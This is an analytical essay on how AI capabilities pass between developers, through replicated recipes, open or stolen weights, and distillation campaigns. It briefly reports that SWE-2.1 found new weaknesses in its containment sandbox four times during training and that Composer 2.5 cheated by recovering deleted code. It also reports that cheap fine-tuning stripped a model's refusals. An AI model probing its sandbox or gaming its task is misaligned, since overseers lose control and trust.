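Many projects described as replications of R1 simply trained models on its outputs. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes a more ambitious project, Open-R1, in which Hugging Face planned to reproduce the models distilled from R1, then the pure reinforcement learning, and finally the full sequence of training stages. A good distilled model shows that R1's outputs are useful for training, but only the last two steps test whether DeepSeek's written recipe is enough to replicate R1.

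Zhang and colleagues list 15 other models trained with reinforcement learning after R1. Four started from models that had already learned from R1's outputs. None had more than 32 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion, so these projects tested DeepSeek's method on a small scale and did not reproduce R1 itself. The survey shows more progress on replacing the missing data, with researchers preparing at least 16 public question sets for reinforcement learning within about 100 days. The sets ranged from about 1,000 to 773,000 questions.

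Some of the scores may be too high because the training data included test questions. Most of the datasets for imitating R1 drew on the same few collections of mathematics problems, and only two of the projects' technical reports described proper checks for overlap with the tests. One team found that several popular datasets contained questions from a standard mathematics benchmark.

The replications have also become evidence in a dispute about how DeepSeek trained R1. Some people at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from them when it published a peer-reviewed version of its report in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who could not rule out such copying but thought other teams' results meant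 that R1's performance could be explained without it. That seems right for the reinforcement learning stage. But the teams mostly started from Qwen models, whose pre-training data, like that of DeepSeek's base model, may have included AI-generated text from the web. The replications therefore can't show how well the recipe works on a base model trained without such text.

The reviewed version added technical details but still omitted the training data. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, says DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a harsher commentary, which objects that the missing data makes the work hard to reproduce. For a rival's purposes, Kambhampati's description is closer to the truth, because a competitor doesn't need the exact dataset that a scientist may need to check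 DeepSeek's claims, only other data that works about as well.

### Ideas short enough to copy

Written descriptions capture architecture insights more fully. The architecture was never a serious obstacle in the GPT-3 cases, since OpenAI had described it and Meta could use the same one. Even an outline can be enough for a skilled team, as it was with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

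Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before DeepMind published its full paper. They knew that DeepMind's network compared related proteins using attention, predicted the structure in one continuous process and had a component that handled rotations in space correctly. They did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2.

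The outline therefore helped a lot, though it is hard to say how much without knowing what the same team would have achieved without it. The missing details may not explain the whole shortfall, because RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much training compute.

Small ideas from public projects can reach large developers too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest produced Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). *Aster*, a 2026 paper on an AI research system, mentions that the Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train its large model Kimi K2. Muon is part of a training recipe, but like many architecture insights it is easy to describe and add to existing code.

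| Original result | What followers had to work with | Delay | Followers' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A detailed paper | 23 months | About as good |
| AlphaFold 2 | An outline of the design | 7 months | 80, against 90 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a Qwen model | The algorithm and a target score | 2 months | 50%, against 47% |

More written detail did not mean a shorter delay. GPT-3's followers had far more to read than AlphaFold 2's, but an attempt to copy GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while the teams in the other two cases could afford to make mistakes and try again. A leaked description is therefore most useful to a rival when each test is cheap, as with many post-training methods, and least useful when the only real test is a full pre-training run.

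### The replications nobody hears about

Researchers and companies have little to gain from publishing a failed replication. EleutherAI's failure is well documented partly because the group worked in the open. A company that spent three months on R1's method and gave up would probably say nothing. Yu and colleagues took two months, but they are one successful team, and the typical time could be much longer.

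Successful replications can also stay secret, because a leading developer that reproduces a competitor's method has no reason to announce it, as the rumour about Anthropic and o1 illustrates. Published cases probably make replication look more reliable than it is and omit some of the fastest examples.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people try to copy results they have heard of. A training trick that leaves no visible trace will never appear in a study of replications, however valuable it is. The cases are therefore a good guide to famous models but not to the private improvements inside a recipe, which a developer may be able to protect for much longer.

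### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

Engineering expertise was the second-biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3. If AI agents can now do that engineering, a short description could help an inexperienced rival more than it would have in 2020.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun. Each of their 19 tasks gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next record. Some agents also received a hint about the improvement, in the form of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a description in ordinary language or a miniature research paper. Zhao and colleagues then measured how much of the human improvement the agent recovered:

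share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8 and the agent managed 9, it recovered half of the improvement. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could run their programs, fix errors and build on their best attempts. They struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints. Human teams working on a larger scale struggled too. But the agents' tasks were far easier than a real replication, since the agents began with working code and could test an idea in minutes.

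Zhao and colleagues contrast their test with PaperBench, also from 2025, in which agents must write code that reproduces the findings of research papers. The speedrun tests agents on a series of improvements toward a single goal, so its results are easier to compare but it covers a narrower range of skills.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. Earlier agents had struggled to repeat old improvements to the speedrun, but by February 2026 three AI systems had built on the best human work to set new records. *Aster* (2026) describes the third, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of work. This was a small gain for a record that had started at 45 minutes, and it came from more efficient code rather than a new training method.

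*D2K-Bench* (October 2026) is the closest recent test of how much a hint helps. Agents write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips, with and without guidance from an expert's design. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced correct programs for all 26 tasks in both conditions. For each of three speed targets, guidance raised the share of programs across the models that were correct and beat the target. This suggests that an expert's help could still make good agents' kernels faster, even though they no longer needed it to write working ones.

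The choice of agent makes a large difference. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had to design and train a small language model, with a limit of 20 minutes per training run. Their goal was to minimise prediction error, measured in bits per byte of text. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.87 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.97. GPT-5.1-mini failed completely because in 33 experiments it never converted its error into the right units. A rival that can use only weak models would still need people to catch mistakes like that.

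Agents can therefore supply much of the missing skill when they can test their work quickly and measure the result with one number. Yu and colleagues' repairs partly fit this description, because the loss of variety and the runaway length of answers could be seen in the training records. An agent could probably suggest most of the same fixes now, but checking each one would still require a long training run on a 32-billion-weight model, and each check would cost far more at the scale of a leading model. None of these tests shows an agent filling the gaps in a full pre-training recipe.

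Repeating the 2025 speedrun test with current models would not settle the question, because the old records are public and the models may have learned the answers in training. A developer could run a better test with one of its own unpublished improvements. It could give an agent the short description an employee might pass to a friend, along with a realistic budget for experiments, measure how much of the gain the agent recovered, and then repeat the test without the description. If the two results were close, the secret would already be worth little, because a rival's agents could find the improvement themselves. If only the agent with the description succeeded, a few leaked sentences could transfer most of the gain to any rival with a good agent and enough chips.

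## What developers have done with another developer's weights

An open-weight model is the closest public equivalent of a stolen one, because any competitor can download its weights. Several companies have trained such models further and sold the results. Their experience is the best available guide to what a thief could do with a closed developer's weights and what else it would need.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

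On 19 March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a new model for its coding tool Cursor. The launch post did not name the model it was built on. An independent developer soon identified the base model as Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released with open weights in January. Anysphere co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to Dataconomy. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models.

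The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how they chose another developer's model and trained it further. They compared possible base models on running costs, coding knowledge, ability to keep track of changing information, and how well each predicted the text of Cursor's own code. They chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and activates 32 billion of them for each token. They continued its pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code, and finished that stage with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments that closely imitated real Cursor sessions, with the same tools.

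The team used a smaller Qwen model to test whether the extra pre-training was worth doing. They gave copies of the model three different amounts of extra pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 73.7% on a set of software problems in several programming languages. Cursor's previous model scored 47.9% and 65.9%, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, in May, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third on an independent index of coding agents. So Cursor, which had never pre-trained a large model, had a competitive product about two months after Kimi's weights appeared.

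Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from Moonshot's base model. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. By these figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model had taken for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. Both shares are rough, since Cursor presumably had to estimate how much compute Moonshot used.

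On this measure, the weights saved Cursor only a quarter of the compute in its first model. They were probably worth more than that, because Cursor also avoided the experiments and failed runs that come before a first large pre-training run. Share of compute is also a poor guide to share of capability, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already has some ability, and Kimi K2.5 provided that.

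### How much further training adds

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has published scores for several of its models alongside scores for the open-weight models it started from. The table combines results from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, 2026). Each cell gives the base model's percentage score, then the score after Cognition's training.

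| Cognition's model | Base model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 (July) | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1 → 42.3 | 72.7 → 81.5 |
| SWE-2 (September) | Kimi K3 | 44.2 → 50.0 | 88.3 → 92.8 |
| SWE-2 Flash (November) | Inkling-Small | 21.5 → 45.5 | 64.7 → 89.2 |

Cognition gained most from the base model that was weakest at coding, Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. Moonshot had already put both Kimi models through extensive reinforcement learning, so they had less room to improve. Cognition also gave Inkling-Small more training than the Kimi models, including a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs and code before any reinforcement learning.

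SWE-2 came out 45 days after Moonshot released K3's weights. In late November Cognition released SWE-2.1, which was also trained from K3, but for longer and on a wider range of tasks. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it scored 41.3% on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2 and 19.9% for K3.1, Moonshot's own update to K3. SWE-2.1 beat K3.1 on four of Cognition's five main benchmarks and lost the fifth by about 10 points. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, beat SWE-2.1 on all five, by 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 21 on ProgramBench.

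A company with another developer's weights and good post-training can thus overtake that developer in a speciality within four months. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, and a company tends to train for what it chooses to measure. But SWE-2.1 also beat K3.1 by at least 12 points on two of the other tests, so this tendency is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

### American companies and Chinese weights

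Most companies that download weights do not plan to build a better model. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American firms that use Chinese models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

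Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports what the companies told investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

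Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures therefore show little about how widely companies use Chinese AI. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, but downloads don't measure regular use.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, so they have a reason to make dependence on those models sound alarming. But the usage figures come from the companies, and they fit the view that weights immediately raise the holder's capability. Airbnb got a working assistant without doing its own pre-training, though it still had to adapt the model and pay for servers.

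### What it costs to train, adapt and run a large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and activates 104 billion for each token. A smaller South Korean model gives a rough idea of what it would cost to pre-train a similar model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active weights and a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, that comes to $3.4 million. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of active weights, so pre-training a model of K3's size on the same amount of text would cost about $11 million. K3 was probably trained on more text. The estimate also leaves out data, salaries and experiments, and experiments usually take more compute than the final run.

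The cost of further training depends on what the holder wants. For Composer 2, Cursor used three times as much compute on further training as had gone into the base model. Doing the same with a model of this size would cost a little over $30 million. Removing most of a model's refusals takes much less training and costs a few thousand dollars.

K3's files take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, but the chips that run the model need to hold all of it in fast memory. The Chinese essay *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost more than 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw about 45 kilowatts. Renting 64 chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $6,000 a day. A slower set-up could be cheaper, and the headline of 张 (2026), *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum at 2 million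 yuan (roughly $280,000).

| What a holder might do with a K3-sized model | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Pre-train it from scratch (final run only) | $11 million or more |
| Train it further with three times the base's compute | Over $30 million |
| Remove most refusals | A few thousand dollars |
| Run it for a small group on rented chips | $6,000 a day |
| Buy the chips to run it for a small group | $2.4 million |

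Serving a model to the public can take a lot of computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, and running the model takes about two, so serving three tokens takes as much arithmetic as training on one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. If one model handled all that traffic, the work would equal pre-training the model on 13 trillion tokens every day. The actual amount of work is lower, because many of the models Fireworks hosts are smaller than K3 and its servers can reuse work on repeated text, but a service of that size still needs thousands of chips.

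Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company that stole a leading model to sell access to it would face the same shortage, but a group that wanted the model for a few weeks of hacking would not.

### How well safeguards survive

The House report contains one clear measurement, for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. As released, the model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests. After further training at an estimated cost of $4,400, it refused between 3% and 6%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified the model as the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. An American developer reported that it could build complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to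 Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

This evidence comes from one model, and a refusal rate does not measure the quality of the answers the model does give. But light training usually leaves most of a model's abilities intact, so the safeguards probably did little more than add a few thousand dollars to the cost of misuse, which anyone with the money to run such a model can afford.

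Someone who holds a model's weights can also make the model more dangerous without meaning harm. Cognition trained SWE-2 Flash partly on cybersecurity work to help defenders, and its score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 11.3% to 34.8%. Cognition decided not to publish the weights for now and is arranging to share them with trusted partners. SWE-2.1 scored 80.0% on the same test, compared with 36.1% for SWE-2. During training, SWE-2.1 four times found new weaknesses in the sandbox meant to contain it, and an alarm alerted the researchers each time. Cognition put safeguards around SWE-2.1, but nobody can make others who download K3 do the same.

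Attackers already use open models. According to the House report, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that relied on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear from the report whether the hackers ran the weights themselves or used someone else's service, and how much the model contributed.

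### What weights reveal about how a developer made them

A programmer cannot read a model's trillions of weights like source code, but their arrangement reveals the architecture, and an open release normally includes a configuration file that describes it. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports what outsiders learned from K3's file. The model has 93 layers. In 69 of them, attention uses a fixed-size summary of the text, which limits the computing resources needed for long documents. The other 24 have access to the whole text. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks.

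Moonshot had used nearly the same ratio of the two layer types in a model with about 1/58 as many weights. A rival could therefore learn that the design still worked in a much larger model, which is hard to find out without paying for a large training run.

Open models can also reveal some of their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models*, a paper from October 2025, found that they readily reproduce material from their post-training, often in different words. A search for near-exact copies would have found only about a tenth of this material. When the researchers trained a base model on the recovered examples, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance, much as a student model does in distillation.

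Developers can't read the rest of the training recipe from the weights. Cognition knows that Moonshot trained a separate version of K3 for each combination of subject and level of effort, then merged them through on-policy distillation, because Moonshot described this in its technical report. Cognition would have had great difficulty working it out from the finished network. The weights also contain no record of the order of the pre-training data, the graders for reinforcement learning or the experiments that failed.

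### Whether a holder can build a better successor

No developer described here made a better model from another developer's weights alone. Cognition and Cursor started from such weights and improved on them with their own training recipes and data. Cognition tripled its number of training environments for SWE-2 and developed its own way of training the model to work at several levels of effort. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

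The companies also depended on Moonshot for each new generation. On FrontierCode 1.1, K3 scored 14 points higher than K2.7 Code before Cognition trained it. Cognition's training added 12 points to the older base and 6 to the newer one, so its September model would probably have been worse if Moonshot had stopped publishing in July. A thief who copied one model would be in the same position unless it could also steal the next one. With SWE-2.1, though, Cognition got another large gain from K3 two and a half months after its first attempt, so a base can stay useful for a while.

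Cursor has chosen to stop building on the Kimi weights. It announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceX's AI division using ten times as much total compute. Huxiu's *Cursor1.5T新模型放弃Kimi基座，600亿美元股票换Cursor，马斯克第一刀砍向微软GitHub* (2026) reports that the project used more than 100,000 chips for a model with at least 1.5 trillion weights. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) presented the model Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

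SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on all four benchmarks in Cognition's September comparison. A company using another developer's weights can evidently match a much richer competitor for a time, at least in coding. Even with such weights, Cursor needed a very large number of chips once it wanted to design and pre-train its own base model.

### Weights that can do AI research

The expectation that weights will raise a rival's capability but not speed up its progress depends on what the model can do. If the model can write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, a rival with its weights can use it for research as well as in products. The rival can run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to build a successor that is even better at research.

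A rival's chip supply seriously limits what it gains from a stolen model, because the chips that run the model could otherwise run experiments. Greenblatt models a rival that doubles its research labour by running a stolen AI. The rival's progress is 46% faster if it has spare chips to run the AI on, about 32% faster if it has to take a fifth of its chips away from experiments, and about 7% faster if it has to take half.

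In the earlier example of a rival 12 points behind, a gain of 32% would extend the time the gap takes to reopen after the theft from two years to almost three. But the leader also has the model, and will soon have a better one, so the rival would catch up permanently only if it used the model more effectively than the leader did.

There is some evidence that models already help their holders in this way. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in the graders for the model's later training. Cursor used AI agents to discover that Composer 2.5 was cheating. In one case, Composer 2.5 had recovered deleted code from a leftover file. METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests a much larger effect at a developer with plenty of chips and a stronger model.

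None of this isolates the value of holding the weights. Cognition could have rented a closed model to check its graders, and any developer can pay for AI help with research. Theft speeds up a rival's progress only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best one the rival could use anyway. That advantage might be small for a model already on sale. It would be larger for a model a company keeps for its own researchers, or for a rival that cannot get an account. A thief could also ignore usage limits and any rules against using the model to develop competitors.

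Cognition's release dates show no obvious acceleration. SWE-2 came 64 days after SWE-1.7, and SWE-2.1 came 75 days after SWE-2. This is weak evidence, because companies release models for many reasons, but a dramatic effect from having K3's weights should have been visible. For now, the argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but exaggerated if it implies that a rival with few chips could take off on its own. As with stolen recipes, it applies most strongly to a rival that already has plenty of chips.

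### How theft would differ from an open release

Moonshot wanted people to use K3, so along with the weights it published a technical report and three pieces of the software infrastructure behind the model's training. Six hosting and software providers outside China supported K3 on the day of its release, and so did Huawei's chips. A thief would get none of this help and might have to write its own software to run the stolen model, particularly if the original developer had built it for unusual chips. An insider who took the code along with the weights would remove much of that difficulty.

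A legitimate holder of the weights must obey their licence. K3's licence permits most commercial use but sets extra conditions for large companies that offer the model as a service, and the House report warns that some new licences require big customers to negotiate separate agreements. A thief would ignore the terms, but could not easily sell the result in countries where the original developer could sue, and the Composer 2 episode suggests that the model's origin would also be hard to hide in a public product. These obstacles would not affect a government that used the model in secret.

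Two of the few known leaks of model weights helped hobbyists, but neither enabled a serious competitor to overtake the leading developers, whose models were better. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Programmers soon got the model running on ordinary laptops. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, the French company's chief executive, then said that Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2.

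A thief who took the best closed model of 2026 would start with a more capable model than Cursor or Cognition did, since open models still trail the leading closed ones. The thief could use the model's full ability as soon as it ran, whereas Cognition's model was still behind Claude Opus 5.5 after two rounds of training on K3.

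## Reported distillation campaigns and the gap between developers

Few rivals will ever obtain the weights of a leading closed model, but anyone with an account can collect its answers. In 2026, American developers accused several Chinese competitors of doing this on a very large scale to train their own models. The accusers can count the requests from accounts they linked to a competitor, but they can't see how the competitor used the answers or how good its next model would have been without them.

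### What American developers reported

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. (An exchange is presumably one request and one reply.)

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
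| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, safer wording for politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, partly because records of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax evidently valued the new model's answers more than those of the older one. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much the campaign improved MiniMax's finished model.

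OpenAI and Google gave similar accounts with fewer numbers. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on 12 February accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, adds that OpenAI described code that DeepSeek employees had written to collect outputs automatically. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract reasoning traces, but CNAS notes that Google did not name a culprit.

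The reported scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

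Anthropic published much higher figures in September. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) gives the total as nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba between May and July. Those 151 million probably include many of the 29 million from the June letter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the September figures, also covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it may overlap with the February post. Adding up the three announcements would count some exchanges twice.

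That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu AI) of industrial-scale distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve came out after R1's first release in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or got the period wrong. Either way, the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

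They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5. If both statements are right, Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and launched K3 in that time. That is plausible for post-training, and much faster than capability transfers through any other channel except weights.

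The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had already denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the practice is widespread, but complains of fake accounts and broken terms of use.

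### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that some companies now sell software that automates it.

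The individual projects are small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, a team at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers, some of them at the food-delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o to write plans that taught a smaller model to coordinate several agents.

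A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly in training. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

This is good evidence that the practice is common and that its users find it helpful, but weak evidence about the leading Chinese models. A company has no reason to publish a paper about breaking a supplier's terms, and the published projects used thousands of examples rather than millions. In government documents, Chinese officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

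### From exchanges to tokens

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much usable text a rival collected. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. The table applies the same assumption to the other reported figures.

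| Reported activity | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's unnamed culprit | 100,000 | 1 to 2.5 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | 290 to 725 billion |
| All campaigns in Anthropic's September report | 200 million | 2 to 5 trillion |

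Developers use far less text than this for SFT. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on an SFT dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. Epoch AI, cited by CNAS, estimates that R1's SFT dataset contained about 6.4 billion tokens. MiniMax alone would have collected at least 20 times that amount.

CNAS slightly overstates the gap when it says that the February total, even divided among three companies, exceeds R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's dataset. The actual shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than R1's dataset.

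Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. That seems right, since some of them asked Claude to grade answers or reword sensitive ones. But on Lambert's own assumption, their volume is a quarter to more than half of what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, so the effect could have been large if every exchange had been a well-chosen reasoning trace.

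The largest totals are hard to believe as counts of training text. Two to five trillion tokens is between an eighth and a third of the amount used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model, and no developer is known to fine-tune on nearly that much. The totals may be inflated partly because a coding agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a session has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The exchanges grow from 1,000 tokens to 20,000 and total 210,000, but only 20,000 of those tokens are new. If Lambert's rate includes this repetition, the useful volume could be a tenth of the estimate or less.

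Some of the traffic was probably not meant as training text either. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own software development. Lambert points out that developers often use many tokens to clean and refine data they already have, producing only a few good training examples. Such work helps a rival, but the resulting dataset is much smaller than the token count suggests.

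So the reported campaigns were big enough to supply the fine-tuning data for a leading model, even if they were a tenth of the reported size. Their size doesn't show whether that data made the models much better.

### How far behind the followers are

If distillation closes the gap between developers, the size of the gap ought to tell us something. The usual measure is a lag in time:

lag = date of the follower's release − first date on which a leading closed model had the same score

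Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and measured each lag from the day the weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release in December.

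By these dates, Kimi K3 only equalled a model older than Fable 5, whose answers Moonshot had reportedly just collected. Copying Fable 5 may well have helped K3, but K3 still did not match it.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo when its weights came out | 6 months |
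| Just Security | Chinese and American models, longer-run average | 7 months |

The estimated gap depends heavily on the index used. A reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind on the ECI, because GPT-5.5 Pro had first beaten its score in April. That is about three times Raschka's figure for the same model. An index that gives more weight to coding will favor a developer that concentrates on coding.

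The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range from about 148 to 159. The bottom of that range would put K2.6 at least eight months behind, because GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, while the top would put it level with the best models on sale. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the ranking is more certain than the range suggests, but a difference of a month or two between two estimates means very little.

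A developer's measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model itself had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so followers look closest just after a release.

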